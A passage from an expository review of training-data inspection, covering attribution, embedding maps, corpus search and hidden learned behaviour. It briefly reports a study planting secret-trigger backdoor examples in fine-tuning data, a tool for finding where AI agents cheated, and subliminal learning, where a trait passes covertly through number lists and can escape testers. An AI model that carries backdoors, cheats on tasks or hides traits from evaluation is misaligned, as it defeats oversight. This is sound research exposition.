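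Nautiyal also computed a gradient for each response separately, using newly generated responses. After correction for how fluent the responses were, the targeted method had an AUC of 0.49, 0.62 and 0.63 in the three runs, where 0.5 is guessing. With a fresh set of responses from the second model, the AUC fell from 0.62 to 0.53. Someone who did only one run could have concluded either that the method worked or that it didn't.

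The one consistent result was that the gradient for the word "QZXBT" itself pointed in a similar direction to a target built from places where the model had actually used the word. This agrees with Yu and colleagues' finding that the evidence is concentrated in a few words. The experiment covered only one artificial habit in a small model and used a simplified TRAK-style method, but it is still a good reason to compare any attribution method with a ranking by gradient size before trusting it.

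### Causes and similar texts

Some systems that offer "attribution" look for similar text and don't estimate the effect of removing training examples. OLMoTrace, for example, searches the training data for passages that match the output word for word. A match shows that the words were in the data, but not that the model would have answered differently without them.

In *DataDignity*, Li, Banburski-Fahey and Lanier (2026) aim to give an auditor a short list of documents that support an answer, and call influence "a complementary causal question". They further trained nine language models on 3,537 invented encyclopedia articles. They also wrote decoys that kept an article's topic, name and much of its wording but removed or changed the facts needed for the answer. The strongest ordinary search method put a correct document in its top ten 37.3% of the time, and a ranker trained to reject decoys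 did so 52.2% of the time.

The decoys distinguish documents that support the answer from ones that only look similar, but they don't show whether a supporting document caused the answer. The training data also included paraphrases of each article, so deleting the top-ranked document might leave the answer unchanged.

The distinction between similarity and influence is less clear in some other papers. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, present Steerling-8B, a model designed partly to trace its outputs to training data. In the use they describe, tracing means retrieving similar training data. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Where Did It Go Wrong?*, give each example a signature made from the model's internal state and a gradient of that state, and call the similarity of two signatures an "influence score".

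When they hid examples with a secret trigger in the fine-tuning data, at least 99.7% of their method's top 250 results were planted examples, compared with less than 8% for the methods based on parameter gradients. The planted examples as a group caused the triggered behaviour, which was absent in models trained on clean data. But they also share the trigger with the test prompts, so a search for similar examples would probably find them too. The test doesn't show that the highest-scoring example had the largest effect.

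Similarity and influence often coincide for facts with distinctive names. *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* (Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues, 2026) compares the two. Its method, DABGO, adjusts one copy of the model to make a generated text more likely and another to make it less likely, then finds the training examples whose loss differs most between the copies.

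Each list of examples was tested by training the original model on it for one more step and measuring how much the probability of the generated text changed. For text about Wikipedia subjects, the top match from BM25, which ranks examples by shared words, changed the probability by 159%, and DABGO's first choice changed it by 134%. For literary style, 20 examples from BM25 changed it by 104% and 20 from DABGO by 471%, so shared words were a much poorer guide there.

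This check takes little compute, but it favours examples that resemble the output, because training on a near copy of a text makes that text more likely whether or not the copy influenced the original model. Berdoz and colleagues therefore also retrained models without the top-ranked examples for four generated texts. Removing the examples DABGO ranked highest raised the loss more than removing those ranked highest by the other methods. This is better evidence, but the sample is very small.

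Similarity search cannot find the training examples behind a prediction when they don't resemble it. In subliminal learning, for instance, a model picks up another model's trait from data that show no sign of it.

### Explaining behaviour or choosing data

Researchers disagree about what attribution is for. Grosse and colleagues use it to understand how models generalise and where risks come from. Garima and colleagues expected TracIn to be useful for studying and improving training data. Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) argue in *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* that attribution should be judged by whether it helps developers choose better data for pretraining, the long first stage in which a language model learns from general text.

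A list of the most influential past examples isn't enough for that. A text that taught a model basic arithmetic may have been very influential, but more texts like it could be useless once the model can add. Another text may become useful only after the model has learned the basics. Matlin and colleagues therefore want researchers to find out what property made certain texts useful and then test that property on new data. They set out what evidence different claims need:

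| Claim | Evidence needed | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| These data contributed | An estimate for a stated output and a stated change to the data | Whether similar data would help in future |
| This property explains why | Inspection of the texts and of rival explanations | Whether the model really depends on the property |
| The pattern predicts new cases | Predictions checked on separate evidence | Whether changing the data would have the predicted effect |
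| Changing the data helps | A controlled comparison, including side effects | Whether the explanation was right |
| The data shaped the model's computation in this way | A separately tested account of what happens inside the model | Which data to choose next |

Coalson and colleagues experimented on toxic language in a model with 160 million parameters. Removing the 10% of documents with the highest estimated influence cut toxicity by 10% at most. Removing half of the documents cut it by 33%, but made the model noticeably worse at predicting ordinary text. The document scores did not distinguish toxic passages from common words or from odd words in harmless text. Once the researchers separated these and penalised about 2% of the words during training, toxicity fell to between a quarter and a tenth of its former level.

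The attribution estimates were useful here only after people had worked out what explained them. It is still unclear whether this was worth the resources it took. Matlin and colleagues report no new experiments, and say their position fails if rules derived from attribution can't beat less compute-intensive ways of selecting data when both have the same total compute. The DATE-LM results suggest that simpler methods will sometimes do better. Attribution would be harder to replace in an investigation of one harmful answer, where the aim is to find its cause and there may be no new training run to improve.

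### Reading a ranked list

Even with a perfectly accurate list, a person must still work out what the examples have in common. The same documents might rank highly because they share a subject, a source, a structure or a few words. In the dog-breed experiment described earlier, people who saw the most influential training images gave sound and faulty models the same rating.

An influential example may also be rare but accurate, like some of the suspected label errors described earlier, so a person has to check it before deleting it.

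The list also cannot include examples that are absent from the training data. In the hospital experiment, it pointed to four children whose records were all correct. The fault was that 20 other children were missing. To discover that, someone would have had to notice that three readmissions out of four was an implausible rate and ask where the others were.

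## Maps and search for text collections too large to read, 2016 to 2026

An attribution method returns a handful of documents out of millions, and nobody can tell whether they are unusual without knowing what else the collection contains. Facets Overview is little help here, because in a column of a million web pages nearly every value occurs only once. The cumulative curve is therefore a straight diagonal, and the most frequent value may well be an error page. Photographs are no easier, because a picture 1,000 pixels wide and 1,000 high consists of three million colour values, and a histogram of any one of them doesn't show whether the pictures contain frogs.

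Text and images don't come with columns for topic or tone, so many tools draw a map of the collection. An embedding model turns each item into a list of several hundred numbers. A projection reduces each list to two coordinates, which place the item as a dot on the map. A program then groups nearby dots and names the groups. Any of these steps can add a pattern that isn't in the data or hide one that is.

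### The Embedding Projector

A common way to compare two embeddings a and b is their cosine similarity:

cos(a, b) = Σ aᵢbᵢ / (√Σ aᵢ² × √Σ bᵢ²)

The result is 1 if the two lists point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. A good embedding model gives "The parcel never came" and "My delivery is missing" a high similarity, although they share no words. Domino used the same property to match photographs with phrases.

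Google's Embedding Projector made such comparisons visible in a browser. *Embedding Projector* (Smilkov, Reif and colleagues, 2016) reports that coworkers interviewed informally wanted to look up an item's nearest neighbours, see the overall layout, and find meaningful directions. An engineer building song embeddings, for example, would want "Whole Lotta Love" to be near "Stairway to Heaven" and farther from "Let It Go".

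To show the overall layout, the tool offers principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions in which the embeddings vary most. The user picks two or three of the top ten directions as axes. This projection can shrink distances but never increase them, so dots that are far apart on the chart are also far apart in the original embeddings, while dots that touch may differ along a direction the chart leaves out.

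Users can also define their own axis by entering two searches. The program averages the positions of each set of results and draws the axis from one average to the other. With a collection of short email replies, this revealed a regular relationship between phrases ending in a full stop and phrases ending in an exclamation mark.

Clicking on a dot lists its nearest neighbours and their distances. The program calculates these from the full embeddings, so errors in the projection don't affect them.

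### Embedding Atlas

Later programs could draw far more points. *WizMap* (2023) mentions two that handle billions of points in a browser, and presents a third that adds summaries at several zoom levels. Apple's open-source Embedding Atlas combines a large map with charts of the items' other data.

*Embedding Atlas* (Ren, Hohman and colleagues, 2025) presents a browser tool and demonstrates it on 196,630 wine reviews. The user drags in a file and picks the column to embed. The tool computes the embeddings, projects them onto a map, and finds and labels clusters. Charts of country, price and score, much like Overview's, appear next to the map, and a selection in any chart filters all the others. In the demonstration, selecting wines from the United States, France and Italy within a range of scores leaves 140,732 reviews. Users can also search the text, list an item's nearest neighbours, draw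 contours around dense regions, and export a selection for further analysis.

On an Apple laptop, Embedding Atlas drew 4 million artificial points at 60 frames per second and more than 10 million at 25. Facets Dive could handle tens of thousands of points. These figures cover only drawing, since computing the embeddings for millions of documents is a separate step. Two of the developers compared its features with those of five other tools, but they haven't tested it with users, so there is no evidence yet that people find more with it.

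The map in the wine example can also easily mislead, because the embeddings describe the reviews, not the wines. An analyst who colours the dots by country and sees clusters might suspect that wines from the same region taste alike. But the same clusters would appear for wines that taste nothing alike if critics tend to name the region or the grape, or if a single critic covers all of Italy.

Embedding Atlas also identifies clusters by where dots are dense on the flattened map rather than in the original embeddings. If the projection splits a group in two, the program may give each half its own name.

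### What t-SNE keeps and loses

Embedding Atlas uses a projection called UMAP, while the Embedding Projector offered an older one, t-SNE, from 2008. Both try to keep neighbours together. For each item i, t-SNE converts the distances to all other items j into shares that add up to 1:

pⱼ|ᵢ = exp(−‖xⱼ − xᵢ‖² / 2σᵢ²) / Σₖ exp(−‖xₖ − xᵢ‖² / 2σᵢ²)

Here x is an embedding, and σᵢ controls how fast the share falls with distance. The program calculates similar shares for the dots on the map and moves the dots to minimise the mismatch:

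Σ pᵢⱼ log(pᵢⱼ / qᵢⱼ)

where p comes from the embeddings and q from the map. Drawing two close neighbours far apart makes this sum much larger, because p is large and q is small. For two items that were never neighbours, p is close to zero, so the exact distance between them hardly matters.

The program chooses σᵢ separately for each item so that all items have about the same effective number of neighbours, a setting called perplexity. Items in sparse regions get a large σ and items in dense regions a small one. This evens out the clusters' sizes on the map. In *How to Use t-SNE Effectively* (2016), Wattenberg, Viégas and Johnson projected two clusters, one ten times as spread out as the other, and the map showed them at about the same size.

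They also tried three clusters of 50 points, with one pair five times as far apart as another. At a perplexity of 50, the map showed these distances roughly correctly, but at lower values the clusters looked equally far apart. With 200 points in each cluster, none of the settings they tried gave a good result. When they projected 500 random points with a perplexity of 2, the map showed clear clusters even though the data had none.

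A more basic problem is that t-SNE can't show how strongly a dataset clusters. Bergam, Snoeck and Verma (2025), in *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably*, measure this with the silhouette score:

s = (b − a) / max(a, b)

For a given item, *a* is the average distance to the rest of its cluster and *b* is the average distance to the nearest other cluster. If a document is at distance 1 from everything in its own cluster and 3 from everything in the next, its score is (3 − 1)/3, or 0.67. Adding 100 to every squared distance in the dataset changes the two distances to √101 and √109, or about 10.05 and 10.44. The score then falls to 0.04, which means the documents barely form clusters.

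The t-SNE map, however, doesn't change. Adding 100 to every squared distance multiplies the numerator and denominator of the formula for p by the same factor, exp(−100/2σᵢ²), which cancels out. Bergam and colleagues did this with real measurements of 2,638 cells and got a map that was hard to tell from the original, although the clusters in the altered data were far weaker. The change preserved the order of each cell's neighbours, which is the main thing a t-SNE map conveys.

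A map can also hide clusters that exist. Bergam and colleagues took data with two clear clusters in many dimensions and added a single point at the overall average, and the clusters disappeared from the map. In high dimensions, two random members of a cluster are about 1.4 times as far from each other as each is from the centre, so the added point can become the nearest neighbour of nearly every other point. In *T-SNE Is Not Optimized to Reveal Clusters in Data*, Yang, Chen and Corander (2021) present real datasets whose clusters stay hidden even when the program finds a better solution to its own formula.

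The way t-SNE treats outliers is probably the worst distortion for anyone looking for faults. Bergam and colleagues prove that t-SNE can't draw one point much farther away than all the others. In their experiments, distant outliers often ended up inside ordinary clusters, so a map may place a bizarre document among cooking recipes.

### The gaps on a UMAP map

UMAP links each item to its nearest neighbours, then arranges the items as dots on a map so that the links between dots resemble the original ones. Coenen and Pearce, in *Understanding UMAP*, say it is faster than t-SNE and better preserves the data's overall structure. According to UMAP's *Frequently Asked Questions*, one goal of the method is to make distances between clusters meaningful.

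The evidence doesn't justify relying on those distances. Jeon, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Misusing t-SNE and UMAP for Visual Analytics*, cite a user study in which both methods worked best for spotting clusters but poorly for comparing distances or densities. They reviewed 136 papers and interviewed 12 researchers who use projections and 8 who study them. They blame the misuse mainly on limited knowledge, and several of the interviewed users regarded the two methods as "immune to criticism". *A Critical Analysis of the Usage of Dimensionality Reduction in Four Domains* (2025) found that people commonly interpret the gaps between clusters.

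This mistake has had public consequences in genetics. Simply Statistics' *Biologists, stop putting UMAP plots in your papers* (2024) discusses a plot in a leading journal that showed racial groups as separate clusters joined by curved paths. The algorithm probably produced the curves and gaps. The computational biologist Lior Pachter, quoted in Topos Institute's *Understanding UMAP* (2024), says that UMAP also distorts local structure.

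*Ptolemy* (2026), which draws maps of data analyses, takes a middle position. It treats near neighbours as reliable and a long distance as a sign that two analyses are unrelated, but it doesn't use distance to measure how unrelated they are. Pachter's criticism is a reason to check even near neighbours against the original embeddings.

| On the map | A safe conclusion |
|---|---|
| Two dots close together | The items are probably similar, and a list of nearest neighbours can confirm it |
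| A cluster that covers a large area | It may have many members, but they need not be more varied than others |
| A wide gap | The two groups may differ, by an unknown amount |
| A dot at the top or on the left | None, because the axes have no meaning |
| No isolated dots | None, because outliers may be inside the clusters |

Newer methods such as densMAP and UMATO preserve densities and distances better. Jeon and colleagues somewhat reluctantly suggest that software should choose the projection to suit the question, because warnings have not changed what people do.

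### Checking a cluster

A cluster that appears at several perplexities and from several random starts is less likely to be an artefact of the projection. A user can also pick a few of its members at random and compare their nearest neighbours on the map with those in the original embeddings. If most of an item's neighbours differ, the cluster on the map means little. A standard score called trustworthiness makes this comparison for the whole map, and falls when items that are far apart in the embeddings become neighbours on the map.

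These checks don't catch faults in the embeddings. Muthukumar, Kotamreddy and colleagues found in *Multimodal Data Curation Through Ranked Retrieval* (2026) that several embedding models place text near text and images near images, even when an image and a text describe the same thing. A map of photographs and captions made with such a model would show them in separate clusters. The lists of nearest neighbours would agree with the map, because they come from the same embeddings.

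*Million-scale multimodal pollen microscopy with expert-guided foundation models* (2026) maps embeddings of pollen grains from 15 groups of plants, once using written descriptions and once using images. Both maps group the grains by plant, but only the image map also separates them clearly by geographic origin. That separation could reflect real differences between regions or how the images were taken, and the map alone can't show which.

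Checking a cluster also means reading its members and some items from outside it. A cluster may seem to contain "angry customer complaints" when a random sample from elsewhere is just as angry. Skipping this comparison is the mistake people made with the fenced giraffes. Colouring the dots by source, length and language can quickly show whether one of these explains the cluster instead.

The strongest check on a cluster is to act on it and measure the result. *VERSE* (de Rodrigo, Lopez-Lopez and Boal, 2026) mapped 152 photographed school transcripts and coloured each dot by how accurately a model had extracted the grades. Errors were concentrated in certain clusters, and the team identified the visual features those documents shared. Retraining the model with artificial documents that had those features substantially improved its accuracy. However, the gain was measured on the same 152 transcripts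 used to find the weak clusters, so it could be smaller on transcripts from other schools.

### Fifty thousand dots from 1.5 million records

Xu, Meza Soria and colleagues (2025) used Embedding Atlas to judge the coverage of their training set, Toucan, which consists of 1,527,259 records of language models carrying out tasks with outside tools, such as weather services and code runners. The team mapped a random sample of 50,000 records, about 3.3% of the total, and concluded that the data cover a wide range of topics and that the variations they had added to the basic tasks increased the coverage.

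The map is weak evidence for either conclusion. A projection spreads its dots over the available space whatever they represent, so a map of 50,000 wine reviews would also fill the frame. The team could have tested coverage by plotting requests from real users on the same map and looking for regions with requests but no training records. They could have tested the effect of the variations by comparing equal-sized samples with and without them.

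The map can't show the most obvious gap in Toucan, because missing tasks leave no empty space on it. Xu and colleagues started with about 2,800 tool servers, kept 871 after excluding, among others, those that require an account or key, and had 495 left after further tests. They acknowledge that this omits widely used services such as GitHub and Notion.

A sample of 50,000 is large enough to show the main topics of such a dataset. A kind of task with 250 records would contribute about eight dots. It works much less well for the collections that language models learn from. If k of the N documents in a collection are unusual, the chance that a random sample of n contains at least one of them is approximately

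1 − (1 − n/N)ᵏ

If 250 documents in a collection of 100 million are unusual, a random sample of 50,000 has about a 12% chance (1 − 0.9995²⁵⁰) of including at least one of them. In the other 88% of cases, a map of the sample contains none of them.

A sample would need about 1.2 million documents to have a 95% chance of including at least one of the unusual ones. Embedding Atlas could easily display that many, but on average only three would be unusual, and the user would have to notice those three dots among all the others. Even a map of 4 million dots would contain only ten.

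A map of a sample is therefore better for getting an overview of a collection than for making claims about all of it. *Characterizing Narrative Content in Web-scale LLM Pretraining Data* (2026) colours a map of 20,000 sampled passages by how strongly each has features of stories, but calculates its averages for each source, topic and format from the full set of passages it studied.

### Counting duplicates and test questions

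A computer can answer some questions without a map by going through every document. Elazar and colleagues (2023) built *What's In My Big Data?* around counting and searching, and applied it to ten collections used to train language models, totalling more than 35 terabytes.

Identical documents are easy to count. A fixed formula turns each document into a short number, called a hash, and identical texts always produce the same hash. At eight bytes each, the hashes of 100 million documents take up 0.8 gigabytes, which fits in a laptop's memory. Elazar and colleagues found that about half the documents were duplicates in both RedPajama, an open collection of text, and LAION-2B-en, a collection of web images with English captions.

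On a map, such copies would form a dense spot that looks like a popular topic. In training, a page that occurs 1,000 times has 1,000 times the usual weight unless the developers remove the copies. The count misses near copies, such as two pages that differ only in the date, because changing one character changes the hash.

Elazar and colleagues also searched for contamination, which occurs when benchmark questions appear in the training data. A model may answer these questions from memory, and its score will then overstate its ability. They found contamination for several well-known tests, including the Winograd Schema Challenge, a set of pronoun puzzles, and parts of GLUE and SuperGLUE, two collections of language tasks. An exact search misses reworded or translated questions. A match also doesn't prove that a model memorised the question, since that would require testing the model itself.

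An exact search would find all 250 unusual documents if they had a phrase in common and the user already knew it. Listing the most common phrases wouldn't reveal the phrase, because thousands of cookie notices and copyright lines would rank above one that occurs in 250 of 100 million documents.

### Matching a model's words to its training text

OLMoTrace (2025) takes its search phrases from the model's output, so the user doesn't have to think of any. The Allen Institute for AI built it for its OLMo models, whose training data are public. The program finds the longest stretches of an answer that occur word for word in the training data. It keeps the ones with the rarest words, retrieves documents that contain them, and ranks those documents by how well they fit the whole conversation.

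The program uses an index because reading trillions of words for each answer would take too long. The index lists every position in the text, sorted alphabetically by the words that follow it. To find a phrase, the program looks at the middle of the list, discards the half that can't contain the phrase, and repeats. For four trillion positions, this takes about 42 steps.

A match helps with checking a claim or spotting copied text, but it doesn't prove that the matched text caused the model's output. If a model writes that water boils at 100 degrees at sea level, the program may show a school website with the same sentence, but the model would almost certainly have learned this from thousands of other pages even without that website.

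Long matches are more informative. If a model that had never seen a passage had a one in three chance of producing each correct next word, its chance of producing 30 in a row would be about one in 200 trillion. Such a match is therefore very strong evidence that the model learned the passage from somewhere. If the passage occurs on 40 websites, however, the match doesn't show which copies the model learned from.

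The lack of a match also proves little, because a model can learn a fact from one document and state it in different words.

### Descriptions written by language models

A language model can also read the text in place of analysts. In Anthropic's Clio (2024), a model writes a short summary of each conversation between a person and a Claude model, and a program embeds and groups the summaries. A model then names the groups and arranges them into a hierarchy, so analysts see topics rather than private messages.

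Anthropic tested Clio on 19,476 artificial conversations with known topics. Clio recovered the topics with 94% accuracy, compared with 5% for random guessing. This is a good result, though artificial conversations are probably tidier than real ones. To protect privacy, Clio hides groups below a minimum size, so its results leave out rare behaviour.

Buchmüller, Collaris and colleagues (2026), in *LangLasso*, tested descriptions of single clusters. The user draws a loop around some dots on a UMAP map, and GPT-5-mini explains how the selected items differ from the rest. The team tried three ways of giving the model its information, on four tables of data about penguins, bank customers, foods and shoppers:

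| What the language model received | Quality of the descriptions |
|---|---|
| Averages, ranges and other statistics that a program had calculated | Exact figures, which stayed the same when repeated |
| A random 20% of the rows | Vague wording, missed features and some unsupported claims |
| All the rows | Readable but less precise, and too long for the model with two of the four tables |

The sampled rows led to clear mistakes. For one cluster of bank customers, the model gave the number of days since the last contact as −1, although the average was 0.36. In this dataset, −1 means the bank had not contacted the customer before, so the sampled rows probably contained mostly −1s. In one of three trials, the model also left out the account balance, which averaged about €780 inside the cluster and €1,610 outside it.

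Calculating the statistics first didn't prevent every error. One cluster of penguins contained several species, and the model missed this whichever information it received. Buchmüller and colleagues compared the descriptions with the data by hand and report examples of errors but no error rate. They also tested only tables. A cluster of documents has no ready-made averages to describe, so the model would have to work from the texts themselves, which is closer to the two less reliable methods.

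Docent (2025), from the research organisation Transluce, uses language models to search transcripts of AI agents carrying out long, multi-step tasks, such as those in Toucan. A user can ask in ordinary language where an agent cheated, for example, and a model points to the relevant passages.

Those references make it easy to check the cases the model flagged, but finding the cases it missed requires someone to read unflagged transcripts. If a random sample of 300 contains no cheating, the true rate among all unflagged transcripts could still be as high as 1%, at 95% confidence. Among 100,000 unflagged transcripts, that would be 1,000 missed cases.

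Even a small error rate can also produce far more false alarms than real finds in a very large collection. Suppose a language model reads all 100 million documents, finds all 250 unusual ones, and wrongly flags one in 1,000 of the others. It would produce about 100,000 false alarms, or 400 for each real find.

### Turning text back into features

Sparse autoencoders offer a way to represent texts in something like a table again. These networks split a language model's internal activity into many features, only a few of which are active for any given text. A person or another model names each feature by reading the texts that activate it most strongly. One feature might respond to legal language and another to apologies. According to Ren and colleagues, the map tool Latent Scope already uses such features for search and clustering.

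To compare two datasets, a program calculates the share of documents in each that activate each feature, then lists the features with the largest differences. This is similar to Overview's ranking by distribution distance, except that nobody has to define the columns in advance. *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) compares the answers of ten leading models this way and reports that Grok 4 cleared up ambiguities in questions more often than the other nine. It also reports that the method found larger differences than language models did when asked to compare the texts directly, at between an eighth and a half of the cost.

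Feature names can be wrong, however. A feature called "apologies" may respond to the word "sorry", even in "a sorry sight". Reading only the texts that activate the feature most strongly can hide this, so a better check is to predict which new texts will activate it and count how often the prediction is right.

Many differences can also arise by chance. Testing 50,000 features at the usual 5% significance threshold would flag about 2,500 as different between two random halves of the same dataset. The remedies are the same as for people browsing charts.

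The way the program ranks the differences determines whether rare documents can appear. If 250 documents in 100 million activate a feature that is absent from another collection, the difference in shares is 0.00025 percentage points, and the feature would be near the bottom of a list ranked by difference. Ranking by the ratio of the two shares would bring it to the top, along with many features that occur in only one collection by chance. The program would also have to process all 100 million documents, because a sample of 50,000 would probably contain none of the 250.

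## Behaviour that inspection of the training data does not reveal, 2019 to 2026

Someone who read every training example and noticed every wrong label could still be mistaken about what a model will learn. The same data may fit several models that behave differently. A model may also use a pattern that people can't see, or learn something much broader than any of the examples state. Researchers have produced all three outcomes in experiments, mostly with data they built for the purpose.

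### Fifty networks from the same photographs

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified if it can produce many models that do equally well on held-back data. Their simplest example is an epidemic. Infected people pass on the disease at a rate β and stay infectious for D days. At the start nearly everyone can still catch it, so the number of infected people I grows like this:

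dI/dt = (β − 1/D) I

Early case counts therefore determine only the difference β − 1/D. A growth rate of 0.1 per day fits both an illness that lasts 5 days with β = 0.3 and one that lasts 20 days with β = 0.15. At the peak, about 6% of the population would be infected at once in the first case and about 30% in the second. Even perfectly accurate early counts can't settle which forecast is right. A program that fits the model to them will return one pair of values or another depending on its starting guess.

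The same thing happens with neural networks. D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of ResNet-50 on the ImageNet photographs, changing only the random seed, a number that determines the random choices in training. They tested the copies on the usual validation images, artificially degraded versions of those images, and ObjectNet, a collection of photographs of objects in varied settings.

| Test images | Average accuracy | Standard deviation between copies |
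|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, unaltered | 75.9% | 0.1 points |
| ImageNet, pixelated | 19.7% | 2.4 points |
| ImageNet, contrast changed | 9.1% | 0.8 points |
| ImageNet, brightness changed | 60.7% | 0.3 points |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% | 0.2 points |

The scores of two copies picked at random would typically differ by nearly 3 percentage points on pixelated images, compared with about a tenth of a point on the originals. Scores on the originals did not predict which copy would do better on the degraded images. Copies with equal scores also disagreed on many individual images. Two copies gave different answers for 16% of the unaltered images and 51% of the ObjectNet ones. Thirty copies of a larger network, which had first trained on a much bigger collection, disagreed less often, but still on a quarter of the ObjectNet images.

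The team trained 100 versions of BERT to work out whom a pronoun refers to. All were between 96.0% and 96.5% accurate, but they differed in how strongly they reflected gender stereotypes about jobs. The correlation between a version's gender associations for occupations and the real share of women in those occupations ranged from 0.26 to 0.51.

The copies had identical training data and differed because of the seed. No chart of the data can therefore show which copy will fail, and removing training examples is the wrong experiment for explaining why two copies differ. The asthma pattern, by contrast, was in the pneumonia records, so any accurate model was likely to learn it.

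Inspecting the training data can still show where to test a model. D'Amour and colleagues trained ten copies of a model that detects diabetic eye disease, then tested them on photographs from a type of camera that was missing from the training data. The copies varied more in accuracy on these photographs than on the standard test. A table of camera types would have revealed the gap in the data, but finding out which copies handled the new camera well required running them on its photographs.

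### Images that look mislabelled

An adversarial example is an input altered very slightly to make a model give the wrong answer. With images, the change is usually too faint to notice. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argue that classifiers respond to such changes because they have learned real patterns in photographs that help identify objects but are invisible to people.

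To test this, they took each training image x and picked a new class t for it, such as "cat" for a picture of a dog. They then adjusted the pixels to lower a trained classifier's loss on the new class:

x_adv = the x′ that minimises L(x′, t), subject to ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε

The limit ε kept the change nearly imperceptible. They labelled the altered picture "cat", although it still looked like a dog, and altered and relabelled the rest of the training set in the same way. Then they trained a new classifier on these pictures alone and tested it on normal photographs with correct labels.

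| Training images | Accuracy on normal CIFAR-10 images | Accuracy on normal images from part of ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Normal images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered images, new class chosen at random | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered images, new class chosen by a fixed rule | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Random guessing would give 10% accuracy on CIFAR-10. The last row is the most striking because a fixed rule might label every picture of a dog "cat". A classifier that learned what dogs look like from these pictures would call every real dog a cat and get almost nothing right. To reach 43.7%, the new classifier must have learned from the invisible changes. In the random version, traces of the visible features could also have helped, but a separate analysis by Gabriel Goh found that they could account for only a small amount of the accuracy.

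A person checking this training set would reject almost every label. Confident learning would probably accept most of them, because a classifier trained on three quarters of the pictures would detect the same faint patterns in the rest. Neither check would reveal that a model trained on this data can learn to recognise normal photographs.

To test whether the altered pictures only carry information about the network used to make them, Ilyas and colleagues trained five network designs on pictures made with a single ResNet-50. The designs that learned most from these pictures were also, when trained normally, the ones most often fooled by the ResNet-50's adversarial examples. This suggests that different networks learn similar patterns from ordinary photographs.

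The explanation doesn't cover every adversarial example. Preetum Nakkiran constructed some from which a new model can't learn anything useful. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls such cases "adversarial bugs" and attributes them to blind spots in a particular model.

The altered pictures also don't show how much a classifier depends on invisible patterns when ears and tails are available too. A companion experiment gives better evidence. Ilyas and colleagues rebuilt the training images to keep mainly the features used by a classifier trained to resist adversarial changes. Ordinary training on the rebuilt images produced a classifier that was much harder to fool, so the patterns that make classifiers vulnerable had been in the original photographs. The team argues that if a model relies on such patterns, no explanation of its predictions can be both faithful to the model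 and meaningful to people.

### A preference hidden in numbers

Language models can also learn from patterns that mean nothing to a reader. Cloud and colleagues (2025) reported in *Subliminal Learning* that one model can pass on its liking for an animal through lists of numbers. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, describe the procedure and repeat it:

1. They instruct a "teacher" model to love an animal, then ask it to continue lists of random three-digit numbers.
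2. A program discards every answer that contains anything except numbers and separators.
3. They fine-tune a "student", a fresh copy of the same original model, on 10,000 of the remaining answers. The student never receives the instruction about the animal.
4. They ask the student 50 questions, such as what its favourite animal is, 100 times each.

In a repeat of the experiment with wolves, the original model mentioned wolves in 8.9% of its answers, and one student did so in 50.4%. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) compared each student with a control student trained in the same way on numbers from a model without the preference. The students trained on numbers from a model with the preference favoured the animal more than the controls did, so training on numbers in general doesn't explain such increases.

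A person could read all 10,000 answers without finding any mention of a wolf. Simple statistics may reveal more than reading does. Tang and colleagues counted how often each number came first in the teacher's answers, then drew new numbers at random with the same frequencies, which destroyed every other pattern. The random numbers retained between 40% and 92% of the effect in small Pythia models, but only 5% to 36% in another family, OLMo. Earlier studies of chat models had found that similar changes removed most of the effect.

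For the Pythia models, then, the number frequencies carried much of the preference, and a histogram like those in Facets Overview would show them. Someone who also had numbers from an unbiased teacher could compare the two histograms and see that they differed, but nothing in them would suggest an animal.

### Why the student changes

Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, explain the effect through the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally while processing a text. An instruction to love cats shifts the teacher's activations in a fairly constant direction. They estimate this direction by averaging the difference over many prompts:

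v = average of [h(prompt with the instruction) − h(prompt with a neutral instruction)]

Here h stands for the activations. The shift makes the teacher talk about cats and slightly changes which numbers it generates. When the student learns to reproduce those numbers, its own activations shift in a similar direction, which in this model also produces a preference for cats.

Two interventions support this account. When the researchers removed the shift from the teacher while it wrote the numbers, students acquired almost none of the preference. Undoing the corresponding shift in a trained student removed more than half of the preference. The account also predicts which preferences will transfer. Adding the direction for frogs, giraffes, rabbits or raccoons to the original model didn't make it favour those animals, and students didn't learn to favour them either.

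Teacher and student normally have to start as the same model, partly because a shift that affects both numbers and cats in one model need not do so in another. Cloud and colleagues gave a mathematical argument that, under certain conditions, training on a teacher's output moves a student with the same starting parameters towards the teacher. They found no transfer between models with different starting parameters.

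Tang and colleagues tested that condition on Pythia models with 160 million parameters, across many training settings:

| What teacher and student had in common | Students with a stronger preference than every control | Median increase among those students |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Starting parameters, but not the order of the training data | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Order of the training data, but not the starting parameters | 16% | 1.9 points |
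| Neither | 19% | 0.8 points |

A shared start is therefore not strictly necessary, but without it the effect was usually tiny.

Nief and colleagues doubt that the effect is robust even between copies of one model. They trained the student models with LoRA, which leaves the original parameters unchanged and trains a small addition to them. The preference was strongest when the addition was medium-sized, and it vanished when they trained all the parameters. They conclude that the effect is an artefact of LoRA, but that seems too strong, because Tang and colleagues observed transfer after training all the parameters of a small model.

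Nief and colleagues also found, more importantly for anyone testing a model, that the student's preference for wolves depended on the system prompt (a standing instruction at the start of each conversation). The student mentioned wolves in 50.4% of its answers when it had the same system prompt as in training, but in 12.9% without one. A tester who left out the system prompt could easily have missed the preference.

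### Recovering the hidden preference

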